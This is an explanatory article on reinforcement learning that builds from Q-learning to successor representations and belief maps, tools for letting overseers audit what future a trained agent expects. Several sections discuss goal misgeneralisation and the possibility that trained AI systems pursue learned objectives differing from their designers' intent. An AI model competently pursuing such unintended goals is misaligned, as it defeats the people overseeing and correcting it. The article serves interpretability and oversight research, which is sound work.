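# Goal-auditing predictions built into reinforcement learning agents during training

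## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what its value function leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way, and large language models usually go through reinforcement learning as one stage of their training. Many agents learn to forecast only the total reward to come, but researchers can also train them to forecast events, such as which places they will visit or what will happen three steps from now. In goal auditing, an overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check on the agent, reads these forecasts for signs of what the agent has learned to pursue.

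### A robot on its way to the dock

A robot vacuum cleaner has finished the bedroom, and its battery is running low. It has to get back to its charging dock in the utility room. The bedroom opens onto a hall, which has one door to the kitchen and another to the study. Both of those rooms lead into the utility room.

The state is the agent's current situation, which here is the room the robot is in. The actions are the doors it can take. The designer sets the reward, which is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, such as "from the bedroom to the hall, from the hall to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the dock". A policy can also leave a choice to chance, for example by tossing a coin in the hall. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of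 what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. If the robot has a camera image instead of a room number, this assumption may not hold, because doors in different parts of the flat can look the same.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, docking on the next move counts as 1, on the second move as 0.9, and on the third as 0.81. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the total finite when the task has no end and favours reaching the goal soon. Setting γ to 0.9 can also be read as assuming a one-in-ten chance that the task stops after each step. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so a robot in the bedroom has no reason to prefer any door. At γ = 1 a robot that circles the bedroom for an hour before going home scores as well as one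 that goes straight there.

### The Q-function and one update

The robot needs some way to compare doors, and for that it learns a value function, more exactly a Q-function. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of future reward after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action a, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all the random outcomes that could occur along the way. If the robot takes the shortest way home, going from the kitchen to the dock has a value of 1, going from the hall to the kitchen has a value of 0.9, and going from the bedroom to the hall has a value of 0.81.

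A new robot has none of these numbers. It could finish each trip, add up the rewards and average over many trips, but such averages are noisy, and the robot learns nothing until a trip ends. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. It moves a prediction towards the next observation plus the discounted prediction made one step later. The best-known version, Q-learning, uses this rule:

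Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The state after the move is s′, and "max" selects the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new target and the old estimate.

Suppose the robot's estimate for going from the hall to the kitchen is 0.5, and its estimate for going from the kitchen to the dock has already reached 1. The robot goes to the kitchen and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.2, to 0.7. It rises to 0.8 after the next trip and approaches 0.9 over further trips.

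Value spreads backwards from the reward, one move per run. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a row of cells with a reward at one end, where all estimates start at 0 and the step size is 1. The first arrival at the goal sets the value of the last move to 1. In the second run, the move before it gets 0.9, and in the third, the one before that gets 0.81. The same arithmetic works for any measurable signal, so if another signal replaces the reward r, the agent learns to forecast that signal instead.

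### From the rule to a working agent

Once an agent has Q-values, the simplest policy is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest value in each state. During training the agent usually takes some random actions too, because a robot that always chose the door with the highest value might never learn what is behind the others.

Most agents that use neural networks also learn from stored experience. A replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state from past steps, and the learning program samples these steps at random. The program can reuse each step many times, and random sampling breaks up runs of nearly identical consecutive steps that would make training unstable.

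The steps in the buffer come from earlier, less skilled policies. Q-learning can still use them because the "max" in its rule evaluates the best action at the next state, regardless of what the robot did there. Learning about one policy from data gathered by another is called off-policy learning. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is appealing because reusing data reduces how much the agent has to interact with the environment during training.

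The robot in the flat could keep its Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each update would then change only one entry. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) gives this limitation as the reason for replacing the table with a function that has a fixed number of parameters. That function is usually a neural network, which can give a value for a camera image it was not trained on because what it learns about one image carries over to similar ones.

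Q-learning with a table provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. The network's estimates can fail to converge, and for states unlike those in training they are extrapolations.

### Two futures, one number

Suppose the owner of the flat has spread papers across the study floor. The robot is in the bedroom, and its value for going to the hall is 0.81. We can't tell from this value whether the robot will cross the papers. The routes through the kitchen and the study both take three moves to reach the dock, so both give 0.81. More training would not help, because both routes are optimal and all optimal policies for a task share the same optimal values.

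Any sum of rewards loses information in the way the flat example shows. Suppose the designer also gives the robot 1 for each patch of dirt it picks up and takes away 2 for each collision with furniture. Ignoring discounting, a value of 6 could then mean six patches and no collisions, or ten patches and two collisions. It could also mean a certain 6, or an even chance of 12 or 0. Discounting hides timing too, because at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps from now contributes the same amount as an immediate reward of 0.81.

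Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the Q-value as a bottleneck. It measures how good an action is "without explicitly capturing how or why such a conclusion is reached". They also prove that when there are several optimal policies, nobody can reliably reconstruct after training what future the agent expected from its Q-values alone.

If the designer foresees the hazard, the obvious solution is to add a penalty for papers to the reward, which would distinguish the two routes. This doesn't work for hazards nobody listed, but an overseer who can see that the robot expects to cross the study can object even without having thought of papers beforehand.

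Another reply is to run the robot in a simulator and watch where it goes. This is a good test of behaviour, and an accurate simulator will show the route, but it won't show what the robot had learned to expect, which can differ from what happens. Yau and colleagues name several causes of this difference, including replay buffers, systematic biases in the learning method, and training environments that differ from the current one. If the kitchen door was open throughout training and is now shut, a simulated run will show the robot pushing at the door. The owner could learn what went wrong from a record of the robot's expectations, which would show that it expected to pass through.

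Many tools for explaining agents highlight the part of the present scene that drives an action, for instance by marking the most important pixels, but they don't show what the action is supposed to bring about. People usually want to know this when they ask about each other's behaviour. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intention. Saying that a machine "expects" an outcome need only mean that it has learned to predict it.

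### Reward, value function and learned objective

A designer writes the reward, and the agent learns a value function that forecasts it. The goal the trained agent actually pursues, called its learned objective, may differ from both the reward the designer wrote and what the designer wanted.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with a thought experiment. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object, because the training rewards favour neither goal. The reward function does not correct the agent at this point, because the agent's actions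 no longer depend on it once training is over.

If the agent heads skilfully for the red objects, this is goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, an objective that matched the intended one only in training. A robot that jams itself under a chair in an unfamiliar flat has also failed, but this isn't goal misgeneralisation because the robot isn't acting competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that it can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and conclude that training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that the agent will pursue that reward.

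In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. A trained agent will therefore probably care more about things that accompanied reward in training, such as trash ending up in the bin, than about reward itself. Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy don't show otherwise, because their conditions fail outside small problems. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

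The essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not pick actions by comparing Q-values. The argument needs more care for a Q-learner, because its network learns to predict reward and the agent chooses actions by that prediction. But the network learns only from situations the agent has met, so its predictions can be wrong in new ones. If it assigns high value to red objects in the blue-door maze, it predicts reward incorrectly, and a greedy agent that uses it goes after red objects. An error in the value function can therefore lead a Q-learner, too, to pursue something other than what is rewarded.

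Researchers disagree somewhat about what it takes for a system to have an objective. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "mesa-objective" for a criterion that a trained system explicitly represents and uses in an internal search. They distinguish it from the "behavioural objective", which is what a system appears to optimise when judged from outside, and warn that even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, to behave like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour and require no inner representation. Under their definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, so an overseer who has seen only the training runs may have no basis for choosing among them.

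*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* collects three very different predictions about what will motivate powerful AIs: they will value reward itself, acquire a patchwork of context-specific habits, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these would produce behaviour that scores well in training. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Which motivation a system acquires matters in practice because, as Brown and Young (2026) point out in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, today's leading models go through several training stages, some of which developers use specifically to shape the values a system acts on.

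### Expecting, acting on, aiming at

Suppose someone fits the robot with a second output that forecasts which rooms it will pass through, and this output gives the study a high score when the robot is in the bedroom. Whether this means the robot wants to go to the study depends on three separate questions, which need different evidence.

The owner can compare the robot's forecast with its Q-values and with the route it then takes. A forecast that matches one may not match the other. For example, if someone has shut the kitchen door since training, a forecast that the robot will cross the kitchen can match the Q-values perfectly and still be wrong about the route.

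Even if the robot's forecast of its route is always right, it might not affect which doors the robot picks, because the robot might choose by its Q-values alone. Testing this requires changing the forecast and seeing whether the robot chooses a different door.

A forecast of future events includes means and side effects along with ends, so it doesn't show which of them the robot is aiming at. The robot may expect to cross the study, and even choose the hall because of that, when the study is only a way to the dock. The forecast would also include the crumpled papers, which are a side effect. To test whether the robot is aiming for the study, the owner could shut the study door and see whether the robot simply goes through the kitchen or keeps trying to get in.

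## General value functions and successor representations

An agent that learns to forecast something other than reward usually learns either a general value function or a successor representation. A general value function predicts the future total of one chosen signal, such as the electric current a robot's wheels will use. A successor representation predicts the expected number of future visits to each state.

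### A value function for any signal

A general value function, or GVF, has the formula of the Q-function with another signal c in place of the reward:

GVF(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + … ]

Researchers call this signal the cumulant. It can be a sensor reading, or 1 whenever some event happens and 0 otherwise. The agent learns the prediction by temporal-difference learning, with the cumulant c in place of the reward r.

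*Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines a GVF by its cumulant, policy and discount, which together determine what it predicts. The cumulant is the quantity the agent adds up. The policy is how the agent is assumed to behave after the first action, which may differ from how it actually behaves. The discount sets how far ahead the total reaches. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), by Kearney and Pilarski, a discount of 0.99 corresponded to about 2.5 seconds of a robotic arm's movement. The discount can also depend on the state, so a designer can end the sum at a chosen event by setting the discount, γ, to 0 there.

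| Question | Cumulant | Policy | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much reward is coming? | The reward | The robot's own | 0.9 |
| Will the robot soon be on the flower bed? | 1 on the flower bed, 0 elsewhere | The robot's own | 0.9 |
| How many steps until it hits something, if it drives straight ahead? | 1 at every step | Always forward | 1 until an obstacle is close, then 0 |

The last question comes from *Horde* (2011), in which Sutton, Modayil and colleagues introduced general value functions (GVFs). Their definition had a fourth part that later definitions usually omit, a final reward added when the count ends. Horde is a system of many small learners, called demons, that each learn one GVF from the same stream of experience. The researchers ran it on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound and nearby objects.

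For the obstacle question, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. One demon learned from this mixed experience to predict how many steps remained before an obstacle if the robot only drove forward, and its predictions closely matched the observed counts. Another demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet. The team then suspended the robot in the air, and later put it on a wooden floor. After each change, the demon's predictions became accurate again only once the robot had practised stopping under the new conditions. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) recall that the group had learned thousands of GVFs accurately in real time on a mobile robot, all concerning a single policy.

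Sutton and colleagues liked value functions as a format for knowledge because their accuracy has a definite test. A prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches the total that would build up under the stated policy. An overseer can test a forecast of a robot's flower-bed visits the same way, by letting the robot run and counting the visits. But if the forecast assumes a policy the robot doesn't follow, watching its ordinary behaviour won't show whether the forecast is accurate.

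### Counting visits

The successor representation predates general value functions. Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, so that an agent would treat two states as similar when they lead to similar futures. Two spots on either side of a wall are close together on a floor plan, but a robot may have to travel far to get from one to the other, so their successor representations will differ.

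Dayan's version starts from a state. Later versions also fix the first action, which lets us compare the futures of two actions before the agent takes either:

M(s, a, x) = E[ 1(s₀ = x) + γ·1(s₁ = x) + γ²·1(s₂ = x) + … ]

Here s₀ is the current state s, s₁ is the state one step later, and x is the state whose visits we are counting. The term 1(s₁ = x) equals 1 if the agent is in x at step 1 and 0 otherwise. M(s, a, x) is therefore the expected number of visits to x, with later visits counting for less.

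The update has the same shape as the one for Q-values:

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α [ 1(s = x) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x) ]

The action a′ is the one the policy picks in the next state s′. After each move, the program applies this rule once for every state x, so it computes one error per state, while Q-learning computes only one error per move. The rule contains no reward, so an agent can start learning before it has found any, as Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*.

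### The parcel and the flower bed

Suppose a robot at a garden gate has to fetch a parcel worth 10, and the trip ends when it gets there. One route is a shortcut that crosses a flower bed at step 1 and reaches the parcel at step 2. The other follows a corridor and reaches the parcel at step 3. The discount is 0.9, so a visit at step t counts for 0.9 to the power t. These are the visit predictions at the gate once training has finished:

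| First action | Gate | Flower bed | Corridor, near end | Corridor, far end | Parcel | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 7.29 |

A greedy robot takes the shortcut because its value, 8.1, is higher than the corridor's 7.29. Neither value shows that the shortcut goes through the flowers, but the predicted visits to the flowers do, at 0.9 for the shortcut and 0 for the corridor.

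The two kinds of number are linked by an identity, in which R(x) is the reward for being in state x:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) · R(x)

The proof regroups a sum. The Q-value adds up discounted rewards step by step, and the reward at each step is the reward of the state the agent is in. We get the same total if we add up the discounts for all the steps spent in each state, multiply each sum by that state's reward, and add the results. M contains these sums of discounts. For the shortcut, the parcel contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The flower bed contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it drops out of the value when we multiply by its reward.

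The robot needs several trips to learn the prediction of 0.9, because visit predictions spread backwards one move per trip, as values do. If all predictions start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and the robot always takes the shortcut, the flower-bed prediction at the gate is still 0 after the first trip. It rises to 0.225 after the second and 0.45 after the third, then approaches 0.9. An overseer who looked early would see a low number for a route that always crosses the flowers. A 0 can mean either that the robot has learned it won't go somewhere or that it has never learned anything about the place.

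Papers differ on where they start counting steps. The example counts the present moment as step 0, as Dayan did. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of these methods, starts one step later and gives the next state full weight. Counted that way, the number for the flower bed would be 1 and the values would be 9 and 8.1. The vacuum robot example also counted this way, so its reward for docking on the next move was not discounted. The choice doesn't change which route has the higher value, but anyone comparing predictions from two systems needs to know where each starts counting.

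Discounting hides the timing of events in these predictions, as it does in Q-values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a prediction of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to visit a state at step 2 or that it has a 90% chance of visiting it at step 1. The successor representation can also lose the order of events, because it keeps only a total for each state, not the moves between states.

### One general value function per state

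The flower-bed column of the table is the GVF from the earlier list whose cumulant is 1 on the flower bed and 0 elsewhere. Every other column is the same kind of GVF for its own state, so a successor representation is a set of GVFs, one per state, that share a policy and a discount. Blier and colleagues describe each entry as the value the agent would expect if the column's state gave a reward of 1 and every other state gave 0.

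The identity also works for signals other than reward. If the robot knows how often it will visit each state, it only needs the average wheel current in each state to predict the total current for the trip. Sherstan, Machado and Pilarski (2018) tested this in *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation*. Their agent moved through a small grid maze and learned to predict fifty artificial signals, with a new one added every 50 trips. At a discount of 0.9, for at least 45 of the fifty signals, predicting from visit counts gave a lower error than learning the prediction directly, whatever the step size. The direct method was better at the beginning, when the visit counts were still inaccurate.

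This shortcut works only for questions that share the policy and discount of the visit counts. For example, we can't use visit counts for a robot that steers to calculate how long it would take to collide if it drove straight ahead.

### Features and continuous spaces

A table with a column for every state is hopeless for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Successor features replace the states with a shorter list of properties. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of numbers φ, the features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals:

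ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]  and  Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a)

For the parcel robot, the features might be "on plants", "in the corridor" and "at the parcel". The shortcut has successor features of 0.9, 0 and 0.81. The corridor has 0, 1.71 and 0.729, where 1.71 is 0.9 + 0.81 for the two steps in the corridor. With weights of 0, 0 and 10, the values are 8.1 and 7.29, as before. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features equal the successor representation.

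Successor measures deal with continuous spaces by another route. If a position is a pair of exact coordinates, the chance that the robot ever passes through one given point is zero. A program that waited for a hit on that point would wait forever, and Blier and colleagues show that the obvious version of temporal-difference learning breaks down for this reason. A successor measure gives the expected discounted time in a region:

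M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ is in X)

In practice, a neural network takes the present state and a possible future state, and learns how densely the agent's future visits fall around the second. Blier and colleagues derive updates with finite random error for training such a network. The agent is certain to be in the present state, so that visit forms an infinitely sharp spike in the density and needs special handling. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) suggests counting visits from the next step onward, which works well when rewards depend only on the state.

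One advantage of regions over named features is that an overseer who thinks of the flower bed only after training can still outline it on the map and add up the predicted visits inside it. Successor features predict only the properties listed during training.

### What each prediction is conditional on

The prediction of 0.9 for the flower bed applies to only one policy. *Predictive representations* gives a maze example in which an agent's predicted visits to one square on the way to the goal are 0.16 if it wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the best route. If the parcel robot chose its route by tossing a coin at the gate, the prediction for the flower bed would be 0.45, which is not correct for either route.

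Stored experience often comes from several policies, and what the agent learns from it depends on the method. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. Suppose some recorded trips run from the gate through the yard to the house, and others run from the garage through the yard to the pond. Temporal-difference learning on the pooled trips, without policy labels, learns the visits of a single averaged policy, which sometimes turns from the yard towards the pond. It therefore predicts some visits to the pond from the gate, although no recorded trip went that way. A method that learns by picking later states from the same trip would predict that trips from the gate end only at the house. Combining parts of different trips is useful for planning, but the resulting forecast can describe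 a journey that none of the policies behind the data would make.

The prediction also depends on the states or features somebody chose. If the robot's map treats the whole garden as one cell, crossing the lawn and crossing the flower bed produce the same number. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* finds that successor features "heavily depend on a choice of basic state features", even when used for their intended purpose. Letting a network learn its own features avoids the choice but leaves an overseer with a list of unlabelled numbers. Kearney and Pilarski examined working applications of GVFs in bionic limbs and laser welding, and in each one engineers had decided by hand what to predict and how the system should use the prediction.

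The third condition is experience. If the owner puts a fence around the flower bed, the prediction stays near 0.9 until the robot has run into the fence often enough to unlearn it. A change of reward is much easier to adjust to, because the visit predictions stay the same and only the multiplication changes, at least until the robot adopts a new policy. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments whose workings change in ways that a weighted sum can describe. On new combinations of reward and environment in a grid task, the paper's agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for an earlier type of successor features.

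Even with the same cumulant, policy and discount, two GVFs can give very different predictions if they learn from different experience or use different inputs. Low error alone doesn't show which to trust. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, compare two predictors of a signal that switches on and off. One starts to rise before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's previous value, so it always reacts late, yet it has the lower average error. They found the same problem in Minecraft, where an agent had to predict whether it could touch a wall. The version with almost no information about its surroundings scored better on a standard running measure of error, although it predicted a touch only when the agent was already touching the wall. A flower-bed forecast of this type would have a low error but warn of the flowers only after the robot had reached them.

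### Built for knowledge and transfer

None of these methods began as a tool for oversight. Sutton and colleagues wanted robots to acquire general knowledge from their own sensors, and Dayan wanted agents to generalise better between states. Barreto and colleagues wanted transfer, where an agent uses what it learned on one task to do better on another. Their agent stores successor features for several known policies. Given the weights of a new task, it calculates the value of each action under each of these policies and takes the action with the highest value. If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the old ones, before any training on that task.

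*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies the same flexibility to safety. It multiplies one set of predictions by reward weights to estimate value and by cost weights to estimate cost. The agent picks the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the predicted cost, and the program raises λ whenever a trip exceeds its cost budget. If the flower bed had a cost of 1 per visit, the shortcut would score 8.1 − 0.9λ, and the robot would switch to the corridor once λ passed 0.9. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent adapted to changed costs within a few interactions. The method can protect the flower bed only if the designer has thought to give it a cost.

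Yau and colleagues proposed belief maps in 2020 for a purpose other than transfer, which is to show a person what future an agent expected. This purpose calls for different features, because in transfer a feature matters only if some task might reward it. Barreto and colleagues note that when few transitions carry reward, the agent needs no more features than there are rewarded transitions. They also note that one feature can be the reward itself, in which case its successor feature is the Q-function. For the parcel task, a single feature, "at the parcel", is enough. A robot trained with only that feature would have perfect values for both routes but make no prediction about the flower bed.

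## Recording expected state visits while the agent learns

A successor representation can predict an agent's visits well and still have little connection to the Q-values the agent uses to choose actions, especially if it was trained on different data. Yau and colleagues wanted a record of the visits that went into those Q-values, so they update a table of expected visits, the belief map, each time the agent updates its Q-function, using the same experience. Their argument for recording visits during training starts with a small example in which the Q-values are perfect but do not reveal the agent's route.

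### Two routes with the same return

The example has seven states and no discounting. At the start state, s₀, action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, both without reward. At s₁ the agent gets a reward of 2 for a₀ and 1 for a₁, and at s₂ these rewards are swapped. A fully trained agent assigns a value of 2 to both actions at s₀, because the best route through either s₁ or s₂ earns 2. Someone who knows only that s₀ has a value of 2 can't tell which action the agent will take there.

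Yau and colleagues use this example to derive their first theorem, which covers the case of several optimal policies mentioned earlier. When this happens, they write, "it is not possible to produce a post-hoc interpretation due to value ambiguity". Post-hoc means after training, and the ambiguity in this example is the tie between the two routes.

The example looks weaker if we know the agent's first action. Suppose the agent takes a₀, and we have its whole Q-table and a map of where each action leads. It arrives at s₁, where its action values are 2 and 1, so a greedy agent takes a₀ again and we have recovered the full route. The ambiguity returns if we add a state before s₀ whose only action leads to s₀. That action is worth 2, and because the actions at s₀ are tied, we can't determine the rest of the route even with the whole table.

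In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one of the four reviewers objected that a single counterexample shows only that post-hoc interpretation sometimes fails. Yau and his co-authors agreed that it can sometimes succeed, and pointed out that for any one agent there is a trivial explainer that correctly describes only that agent's behaviour. The theorem rules out a general method that would always recover the future an agent expected from any agent's Q-values. For example, we can't rely on a program that predicts an agent's route from the routes of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

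The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use information beyond Q-values, such as stored experience or probes of a network's activations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi use stored experience to train extra networks, called state-wise critics, during or after the agent's own training. A user sorts the possible transitions into groups, and each critic estimates an action's Q-value if the next transition falls in its group. In their test problem, an agent placed power-supply vehicles in three areas before a possible outage, and each group corresponded to a different accident. The critics take the value of everything after the next transition from the agent's own Q-function, so they reduce the agent's later route to a single number.

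### Updating the map with the Q-values

For Q-learning, the two updates are:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, m) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, m) − H(s, a) ]

Here m is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, so the first line is the ordinary Q-learning rule. For each state s and action a, the belief map H gives a table H(s, a) of expected future visits to every state-action pair. The term 1(s, a) is a table of the same size with a 1 at the entry for (s, a) and 0 everywhere else.

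The second line is close to the update for a successor representation, but it counts actions as well as states, because a reward may depend on both. It also takes its next action, step size and sample of experience from the Q-update. The program never uses H to pick m, so the agent would learn and behave the same without H.

The garden robot's shortcut shows the two updates at work. The robot goes from the gate to the flower bed to the parcel, and its last action, picking up the parcel, earns 10 and ends the trip. The step size is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and everything starts at 0. Each cell below gives the expected number of visits to the parcel, counted from the place at the top of the column, followed by the Q-value there:

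| Passes | At the parcel | At the flower bed | At the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 and 7.5 | 0.225 and 2.25 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 and 8.75 | 0.45 and 4.5 | 0.101 and 1.01 |
| Many | 1 and 10 | 0.9 and 9 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

Expected visits and Q-values both spread backward by one move per pass. On the second pass, the bed's targets are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 parcel visits and a Q-value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot updates each estimate halfway to its target, to 0.225 and 2.25. Both estimates are still far too low, but the Q-value is already exactly ten times the number of visits. The same ratio holds in every other cell, apart from rounding.

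### Why the two stay consistent

A belief map is consistent with a Q-function if the two satisfy the identity that links a successor representation to values, here with actions included:

Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

The sum runs over every state x and action b, and R(x, b) is the reward for taking b in x. Yau and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if H and Q both start at zero, this equation holds for every state and action after every update. They use induction, showing that the equation holds at the start and that if it holds before an update, it holds afterward.

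At the start both sides are 0. Now suppose the equation holds everywhere, and the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and lands in s′. Only the values for the pair (s, a) change. We can rewrite the map's update as:

new H(s, a) = (1 − α) H(s, a) + α · 1(s, a) + αγ H(s′, m)

Multiply each of the three tables by the rewards and add up. The first gives (1 − α)Q(s, a), because the equation held before the update. The second has a single 1 in it, at the present pair, so it gives αR(s, a), which is αr. The third gives αγQ(s′, m), again because the equation held before. The total is:

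(1 − α) Q(s, a) + αr + αγ Q(s′, m)

This is the new Q(s, a), so the equation still holds. (One line of the printed proof omits the γ, but this doesn't affect the result.) If the episode ends at this step, the next-state terms are 0 in both updates and the argument is the same.

Yau and colleagues give matching proofs for two other learning methods. Monte Carlo learning updates its estimate after the episode ends, moving it towards the total reward the agent actually received, so the map moves towards the visits the agent made. Double Q-learning keeps two Q-tables to reduce overestimation.

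The proof holds even if the Q-values are wrong, training is unfinished or the agent's experience was atypical. A badly trained agent's belief map still matches its bad Q-values exactly. But the reward for each state-action pair must be fixed. If picking up the parcel gave a reward of 10 on some trips and 0 on others, r would not always equal R(s, a), and the second step of the proof would fail.

Starting at zero is less essential, since the induction works from any H and Q that satisfy the equation. If the map starts with random numbers, the equation can fail at first, though Yau and his co-authors expect a tabular map to converge to the true visit counts eventually.

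### Many maps satisfy the equation

The consistency equation alone barely constrains the predicted visits to the flower bed, because places without reward drop out of the sum. At the gate, a map with 0.81 visits to the parcel gives the correct value of 8.1 whether it has 0.9 visits to the bed, none, or fifty. Each state and action provides only one equation, with an unknown for every state-action pair the agent might visit.

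Yau and colleagues checked numerically that the equation held in each of their experiments. This is a reasonable test for programming errors, but a map that left out every unrewarded state could also pass it. The matched updates are the evidence that the flower-bed entry is right.

A Q-value that starts at zero is a weighted sum of the rewards the agent has received, with weights set by the step sizes and discounts. The belief map adds up the same weights separately for each place the agent visited, whether or not it received a reward there. The proof doesn't depend on the particular values of R. If we kept the same experience and choices of m but gave a reward of 1 for visiting the flower bed and 0 for everything else, the learned value would equal the flower-bed entry of the map. Only the map produced by the matched updates passes the consistency test for every possible reward when the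 experience and choices of m are held fixed.

The result is a record of how the agent arrived at its values, and this record can differ from the agent's current plan. Suppose the robot starts its trips on a porch, one step before the gate, and has fully learned the corridor route. The porch's value is 0.9 × 7.29, or about 6.56. The robot then makes some extra trips from the gate, learns the shortcut and comes to prefer it. After one more trip from the porch, with a step size of 0.5, the porch's value rises to 6.93. The belief map for the porch now has 0.405 visits to the flower bed and 0.405 to the near end of the corridor.

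The robot will take the shortcut, and a simulation would show only that route. But half of the 6.93 comes from what the robot learned about the corridor, and the map shows this correctly. As the robot makes more trips, the corridor entry falls towards 0.

### Blackjack, cart-pole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps in three small standard environments. One was a simplified game of blackjack with an endless supply of cards, in which the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over ("busting"). The agent could hit (take a card) or stick (stop). It trained for 500,000 episodes with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting.

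Blackjack violates the proof's condition on rewards, because sticking on 18 sometimes wins and sometimes loses. The researchers solved this by adding four final states (bust, won, drew and lost), each with a fixed reward, so that chance affects only which state comes next. The added states also make the maps easier to read, because the maps then show how often the agent expects each result.

One pair of maps starts from a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7. The map for hitting has a peak at the starting hand, which every future must pass through, and another at 20. The peak at 20 is expected because four of the thirteen card ranks count as ten. Lower totals have fainter entries because fewer sequences of cards lead to them. The researchers interpret the map as the agent planning to keep hitting until its total is high enough. Since the game has no discounting and a hand never returns to an earlier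 state, each entry is the probability of reaching that hand.

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The positions and speeds are continuous, so the researchers sorted them into 162 bins to make a table possible. For both ordinary Q-learning and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, they compared the agent's maps with simulations of that agent. The deep agent's maps were blurrier. When a reviewer asked what the blur meant, the researchers suggested a low learning rate or poor experience in the replay buffer, and said a table trained at a very low learning rate blurs in the same way. The reviewer also wanted an example of a map revealing something surprising, since the cart-pole maps mainly seemed to show an agent behaving reasonably.

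In the taxi task, the agent picks up a passenger at one of four marked places on a small grid and delivers them to another. A series of maps from one trip shows how the expected route changes as the taxi moves, with separate colours for driving empty and driving with the passenger.

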